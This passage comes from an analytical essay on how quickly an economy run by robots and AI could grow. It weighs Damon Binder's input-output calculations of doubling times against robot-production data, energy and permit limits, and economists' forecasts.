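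The formula leaves out the shortages that rising demand can cause in other steps. SpaceX could make more satellites as launches got cheaper, whereas data-centre builders soon ran short of memory, packaging and power. A large gain therefore also requires the other steps to expand. Robots that worked only on building sites would leave many of those steps unchanged, but robots that could also build and run factories for chips, transformers and turbines might remove several of the shortages that followed Colossus.

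## Calculations of how fast a fully automated industry could grow

Robots able to run factories for chips, turbines and transformers could presumably also run the factories that make robots. Industry could then produce everything it needs to expand, including its workers, and its growth would depend on how quickly it can copy itself. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses government statistics to estimate that speed in his 2026 article series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He assumes that AI and robots can do all the work production requires and, initially, that there is no other new technology.

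### An economy with two industries

Doubling the number of factories today would achieve little, because nobody would be available to work in the new ones. Binder notes in AI Frontiers that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If workers could be manufactured too, there would be reason to reinvest much more.

Suppose such an economy has 100 identical machines, each able to do either of two jobs. A machine in the steelworks makes 10 tonnes of steel a year, and a machine in the machine works turns 10 tonnes of steel a year into one new machine. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. With 50 machines in each place, the steelworks makes 500 tonnes of steel, which the machine works turns into 50 new machines. Ten of them replace worn-out machines and the other 40 add to the stock, so the economy grows by 40% a year.

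No other division of the machines works as well. With 20 in the steelworks and 80 in the machine works, there is enough steel for only 20 new machines, and the economy grows by 10%. The best rate, 40%, is this economy's von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which it can grow if it reinvests everything. It is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it. Producing one new machine a year occupies one machine in the machine works and one in the steelworks, so each machine yields half a new one a year. Subtracting the tenth of the machines lost each year gives a growth rate of 1/2 − 1/10 = 0.4.

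### From two industries to 398

For a real economy, Binder uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief, who developed them in the 1930s, used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The method did well, but Leontief was projecting an economy much like the one he had measured.

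Binder's tables cover 398 American industries in 2017. He combines them with data on the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out. On a path of steady growth,

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

where x lists the yearly output of every industry. A·x is what industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car, and D·x is what they need to replace worn-out equipment. B·x is the stock of buildings and equipment needed to produce x, so growing at rate g means adding g·B·x each year. Consumers get nothing. The highest g that satisfies the equation is the von Neumann growth rate, and the x that goes with it is the best mix of industries, like the even split between steelworks and machine works.

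If labour were free and plants kept their present hours, the growth rate g would be 0.61 a year. With continuous compounding, output doubles every 0.693/g years, which here is 1.1 years. Binder then adds the cost of replacing people. He assumes that a $30,000 robot body, working almost round the clock, can do the work of about four full-time employees, and that a $425,000 share of a data centre can do the thinking for about 130 workers. These costs lower g only to 0.56, a doubling every 1.2 years. If every plant also ran day and night, with realistic stops for maintenance, g would be 0.79 and output would double in about ten and a half months.

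Each row below adds one more assumption to those above it.

| Assumption | Present hours: growth rate | Doubling time | Round the clock: growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel need twice the equipment | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
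| New equipment and buildings take time to start working | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The result also holds for other rich countries. Using coarser tables, Binder gets rates with free labour from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he considers unreliable.

The cost of robots affects growth more than Binder suggests in AI Frontiers, where he writes that even a tenfold increase would not make a significant difference. In his own figures from the series, the growth rate falls from 0.56 to 0.33 if both robots and computing cost ten times as much, and the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1. A robot that costs ten times as much is equivalent to one that does a tenth of the work. The remote-controlled humanoid tested on a building site took 18 times as long as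 a person to put away a tool, so these growth rates require robots far better than today's.

### How construction delays slow growth

Factories and power stations produce nothing until they are finished. To see how much this matters, suppose the capital stock K produces new capital at a rate a, so that it would grow at rate a if new capital started working at once. If it takes L years to start working, the capital that enters service today is what the smaller stock of L years ago produced:

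dK/dt = a · K(t − L)

If K grows steadily, it is proportional to e^(gt). Substituting this into both sides and cancelling gives

g = a · e^(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides because the faster the economy grows, the larger it is by the time a factory opens, and the smaller the share that factory adds. Repeated guesses soon give the answer. For a = 0.8 and a lag of six months, g is 0.594, and capital doubles in 1.17 years, compared with 0.87 years without the lag.

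| Construction lag (L) | Doubling time if a = 0.8 | Doubling time if a = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 years | 0.43 years |
| 6 months | 1.17 years | 0.71 years |
| 2 years | 1.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 5 years | 2.9 years | 2.2 years |

Making capital twice as productive halves the doubling time if new capital starts producing immediately, but shortens it by only a quarter if there is a five-year lag. Faster construction therefore becomes more valuable as everything else improves.

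The lag is shorter than the construction period because builders add materials gradually. If they spend at an even rate, the average lag is about half the construction time, so a five-year lag corresponds roughly to a ten-year project, such as the reactors at Vogtle. An economy made up entirely of such projects could still double about every three years, far faster than any growth in history, provided it had enough robots and reinvested everything.

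Lags slow growth less in Binder's full model than in the formula, because buildings make up only about half of the capital. With a two-year lag for buildings, none for equipment and plants working round the clock, he gets a growth rate of 0.49, or a doubling every 1.4 years. The results table above uses lags of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. A six-month lag fits a factory that takes a year to build, which is typical of China, but it is too short for most Western factories and nearly all nuclear plants.

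Permits fit the formula less well, because a company that waits a year for permission before spending much has little capital standing idle, and it could apply for the next permit while still building the last factory. The larger danger is that the authorities may be able to approve only a limited number of factories a year. If that limit is 500, industry adds at most 500 a year however fast robots build them, and its percentage growth shrinks as it gets bigger.

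### Getting there from today's economy

The von Neumann rate applies only once the economy has the right mix of industries. To reach that mix, machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of American output to about 17%, and construction from about 5% to almost 20%. An economy with too little machinery is like the one above with only 20 machines in the steelworks.

Binder models this transition in the second part of his series. A hypothetical planner decides how much to invest in each industry, without letting anyone's consumption fall below its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States makes so little of them relative to what fast growth requires. Electricity and other utilities take longest, because they are already a large industry and expanding them takes a lot of equipment.

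Utilities take 2.4 years to double if plants run round the clock, nothing delays new capital, and the economy reinvests everything it can. With a construction lag of half a year and half of output going to consumption, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. If only 30% of output goes to investment and the lag is a full year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Tearing down existing buildings for their parts would save a few months at most, since much of the surplus is housing.

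These estimates are optimistic for the early years because the model assumes that the planner never builds the wrong factory and that robots that can do every job are available from the first day. In practice, companies would have to discover which robots work and find the money to buy them. On the other hand, the model starts from the 2017 economy, which had far fewer data centres and robots than the economy that would make the transition.

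### Faster growth with different methods

American factories use methods chosen for expensive labor and cheap borrowing. Robots would change both conditions. In the third part, Binder therefore asks how fast the economy could grow if it changed its methods but used only technology that exists now or existed in the past.

Automated companies would save money by not needing offices, payroll departments or cabs for drivers. They could also save by making things less durable. If the economy doubled every year, output would grow about a billionfold over the life of a machine built to last 30 years, so the machine's contribution would hardly matter for nearly all of that time. A cheaper machine that wears out in a few years would be a better investment.

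Older production methods could also become useful again. Since 1947, American companies have replaced many workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the amount of equipment needed for each dollar of output. Binder calculates that the country's von Neumann rate has more than halved since then. If robot workers were cheap, a 1947 steel mill with many workers and little machinery might expand faster than a modern one.

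With these changes combined, Binder estimates a growth rate of between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. This result is much less secure than the one-year doubling. The faster scenarios assume that permits and administration take no time and that physical construction matches the fastest times on record, though they still allow time for concrete to set. Binder's limits on how cheaply each kind of equipment could be made are estimates by the AI model Claude, unsupported by measurements. Nobody has combined a 1947 mill with robots from the 2020s, so the parts may fit together badly.

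### Energy as the tightest sector

In the fourth part, Binder looks for the sector that most limits growth, using payback time, which is how long a sector's equipment needs to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. A sector with payback time T cannot sustain growth faster than 1/T, and the economy cannot either, because every other sector needs that sector's output.

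In an American economy that ran on electricity from present-day solar farms, power generation would have a payback time of almost 1.6 years, compared with about 19 days for steelmaking and 29 days for machine tools. Energy would therefore be by far the tightest constraint, and the whole economy could grow at a rate of only 0.48 a year. With fossil fuels, the rate could reach 1.15. Making energy free would raise that to only about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

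Binder then describes a solar power system designed to reproduce as quickly as possible. Its thin panels last one year instead of 25, so they need much less material. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, the system would generate as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. After counting the factories that make the parts and the time they take to build, he finds the system could double in about 16 days.

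This is a limit set by physics and materials for a system nobody has built. It depends on a type of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet make at scale, and we can infer little from it about robots or chips, whose supply chains are much longer. But it shows that solar power's payback is slow largely because panels are designed to last. This adds to the evidence from smaller reactors and colliders that a better design can remove much of the building work.

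### Robot production in practice

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers, who become more productive because they have better instructions. Then fully automated factories build more robots and more factories. Finally, machines on the scale of molecules build things far faster than ordinary factories could. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first automated factories would double in about a year, which is similar to the rate Binder later reached.

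Binder's calculations cover only the second of these stages, and he leaves out molecular machines even when he considers advanced technology. The first stage could matter more in the near term. Skilled workers on American nuclear sites spent most of the day waiting, and an AI that reduced such waiting would speed up construction before any humanoid robots arrived.

In their Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) start instead from existing factories and suppliers. They find that robot production doubles about every three years, averaged across robot types.

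| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

These rates mainly reflect demand, so they do not show how fast production could grow. Robotic arms have been useful for decades, but only for some jobs. Humanoid production has grown quickly from almost nothing, and many buyers want the robots for research or publicity. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, companies would have a much stronger reason to build them.

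The tightest physical limit would then be precision gears. An electric motor spins fast with little force, and gears called reducers convert this into the slow, strong movement of a hip or an elbow. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs around six. They also make about 2 million reducers of another kind, and a humanoid needs four of those. Either supply alone would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all the gears went to humanoids. Robots with dexterous hands would need more gears, which would lower the limit.

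Unlike the most advanced chips, reducers do not need clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand starting at the end of 2027 could raise output 10- to 30-fold by the end of 2030. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, which takes six to nine months in China if funding is unlimited and two years or more in most Western countries. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

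Wartime production supports the general picture. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year once it had mobilised. But synthetic rubber took four years to become a large industry, despite huge government spending.

Binder's calculation is based on robots helping to build more robots, which Denain and Rivière leave out. His transition model still gives a broadly similar start, with more than 20 million robots in use after about four years. The two approaches diverge later, once Binder's robots have built enough factories for growth to become self-reinforcing, a phase on which nobody has data.

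### Tasks that stay with people

Binder's growth rates depend most on his premise that machines can do every job in production. Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder from Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. His comment is fair, because the tables list what factories need and don't predict what robots will be able to do.

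Binder replies that a few missing skills would matter less than one might expect, because people freed from other jobs could do the work that machines could not. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then.

The arithmetic assumes that any worker can do any remaining job. Millions of people could help if the task that still needed humans were lifting boxes, but only a few thousand specialists might know how to tune the machines that print advanced chips, and former bricklayers would need years of training to join them. A shortage of specialists could therefore stop growth long before production had increased 20-fold.

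History also suggests that automation has to keep spreading to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, study how much of past growth came from automation. (This is Chad Jones, not the Benjamin Jones whose model of research appears above.) In their model, the tasks that improve least hold back the rest. When Jones and Tonetti stop new tasks from being automated but let existing machines keep improving, productivity growth falls dramatically. This does not contradict Binder, who assumes that nothing is left unautomated, but it means that an economy that is 90% automated may behave much more like today's than like the one he models.

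### Permits, chips, customers and fuel

Binder accepts that regulation will slow the deployment of robots, but doubts that regulation can stop it. He argues that if one American state refused the robots, a neighbouring state would take them and collect the profits. The data centres in Memphis offer some support for this, since xAI put its gas turbines across the state border, possibly for faster approval. But a power line has to cross the land between the power station and its customers, and a company can't avoid a national safety regulator by moving to another state. Competition between states would therefore probably speed up the construction of factories more than that of power grids or reactors.

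Readers of the series have asked whether production of advanced chips could keep pace, since new chip factories take so long to build. Binder answers that data centres make up only about 0.5% of output in his fastest-growing economy, so industry could expand chipmaking well ahead of need. He says he has not studied the question in detail. The current shortage of memory chips suggests that such an expansion can take years.

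The amount of computing needed to control a robot is even less certain. Binder's central figure comes from an estimate of the human brain's computing power whose plausible range covers a factor of 10,000. At the central figure, data centre capital costs about $3,300 per worker. If AI needed a thousand times as much computing, it would cost $3.3 million per worker, and the cost of chips would dominate the calculation. Binder concedes that this would slow growth considerably, but expects the cost of running AI to keep falling. Epoch AI found that the cost of running AI on test questions fell 13-fold per year. If the cost of controlling robots fell at the same rate, a thousandfold excess would disappear in under three years.

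An economy that reinvests everything sells nothing to the public, which raises the question of who would want so many factories. Binder points out that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand could support at least three doublings. Governments might also keep building for military reasons, as they did in the 1940s.

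People could still choose to consume most of what the machines made. In AI Frontiers, Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. In his model of the transition, utilities double in under six years even if 80% of output goes to consumption, provided plants run round the clock and construction causes no delay. Consuming that much would therefore slow growth to well below the maximum, but not necessarily to near its present rate.

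**Fuel.** *The limits to explosive growth*, an article from the Foundation for American Innovation, objects that producing 30 times as much would take more of the resources we now use than the world has. Binder agrees about oil. People have already burned about half of what is recoverable, and building a second economy the size of today's would use up much of the rest. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

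An economy that switched to electricity would grow more slowly. At projected 2030 costs, Binder calculates a growth rate of 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, and 0.50 with nuclear power, compared with 0.79 for today's mix of fuels. At either of the electric rates, output would still double in about a year and a half. Four hours of storage cannot power a grid through the night, as Binder has since acknowledged, and none of the three rates accounts for construction delays. Reactors take at least five years to build, even in China, so a nuclear-powered economy would grow more slowly than he calculates.

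He is less worried about metals. Mining copper takes more equipment per tonne as ores get poorer, roughly 3.3 times as much if the economy grows tenfold. But mining is only about 1% of output, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Iron, which such an economy would need most, is plentiful.

### Why economists expect so much less

Most economists expect much slower growth than this. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 1% to American output over a decade. He in effect assumed that AI would stay about as capable as it was in 2023, so his estimate is of little use for judging the effects of robots that could do every job.

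In newer work, economists consider more capable AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the typical forecast was for American growth of about 2.5% a year. Economists gave an average probability of 14% to a scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, they expected growth of only 3.5% a year up to 2050, which would double output in 20 years and make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than growth of 2.5% would. The median employee of an AI company in the same survey also forecast growth of 2.5% by 2030.

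Binder argues that such forecasts amount to a prediction that full automation will not happen. He is partly right, because the survey's scenario covers "many" tasks, not all, and that difference is decisive if the remaining tasks slow the rest. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if machines did no research, so Binder's result is compatible with growth theory.

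The two sides also measure growth differently, since Binder counts physical output while economists forecast gross domestic product (GDP), which values everything at market prices. Output of steel and electricity could double every two years while GDP grew much more slowly, because spending shifts towards whatever stays hard to produce (Baumol's cost disease). Physical output is the more useful measure for somebody who wants to build a collider or a power station.

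The Foundation for American Innovation also argues that growth rates much higher than 3% are hard to believe, because rich countries already struggle to sustain 3%. This is a good reason for caution about GDP forecasts, but it has less force against Binder's calculation because no country has ever been able to manufacture its workers.

Forecasts of very fast growth also deserve caution. GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, had a default scenario in which the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, according to the podcast episode *Techno prophets try macroeconomics*. That date is almost certainly wrong, since 2027 is less than a month away and there is no sign of such growth. A model can correctly describe what happens after full automation without reliably predicting when it will come.

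### More factories are not the same as more knowledge

Binder's main growth rates measure how fast an economy could build more of what people already know how to build. An economy that grew a thousandfold using 2017 methods would have a thousand times as many steel mills and power stations, but no better theory of particle physics and no treatment for dementia. Growth would lead to technological progress only if some of the extra capacity went to research, and if research sped up as a result.

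Some knowledge would come from production itself. At the 20% learning rate used earlier, a thousandfold rise in the number of robots ever made would cut their cost by almost 90%. A rise that large happens quickly when production starts from a small base, as it does for humanoids.

A larger industry could also fund more research, which starts the feedback loop discussed earlier. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* reports that growth accelerates in standard models if machines do the research as well as the production. Trammell and Korinek likewise treat automated research as a separate step that would speed up the transformation but might not produce it alone.

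Benjamin Jones's formula gives a rough idea of how much science could gain. There, the growth rate of a technology Z is proportional to Z^(φ−1) multiplied by the research effort R. If φ is below 1, progress can be steady only if effort grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty, which gives

growth rate of Z = (growth rate of R) / (1 − φ)

Faster growth in research effort permanently speeds up progress, whereas a single doubling does not. The research effort behind Moore's law grew 18-fold in about four decades, doubling roughly every ten years. If an automated industry doubled research effort every two years, the same formula would give progress five times as fast. This assumes that everything research needs, including instruments, test production and AI to interpret the results, grows at that rate, and that no physical limit slows progress.

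It also assumes that more effort shortens the wait for results. This is true of collecting data with colliders, but a dementia trial would take just as long however many hospitals and laboratories robots built. AI research would probably benefit first, because researchers can use new chips directly to run more experiments, many of which finish within hours or days.
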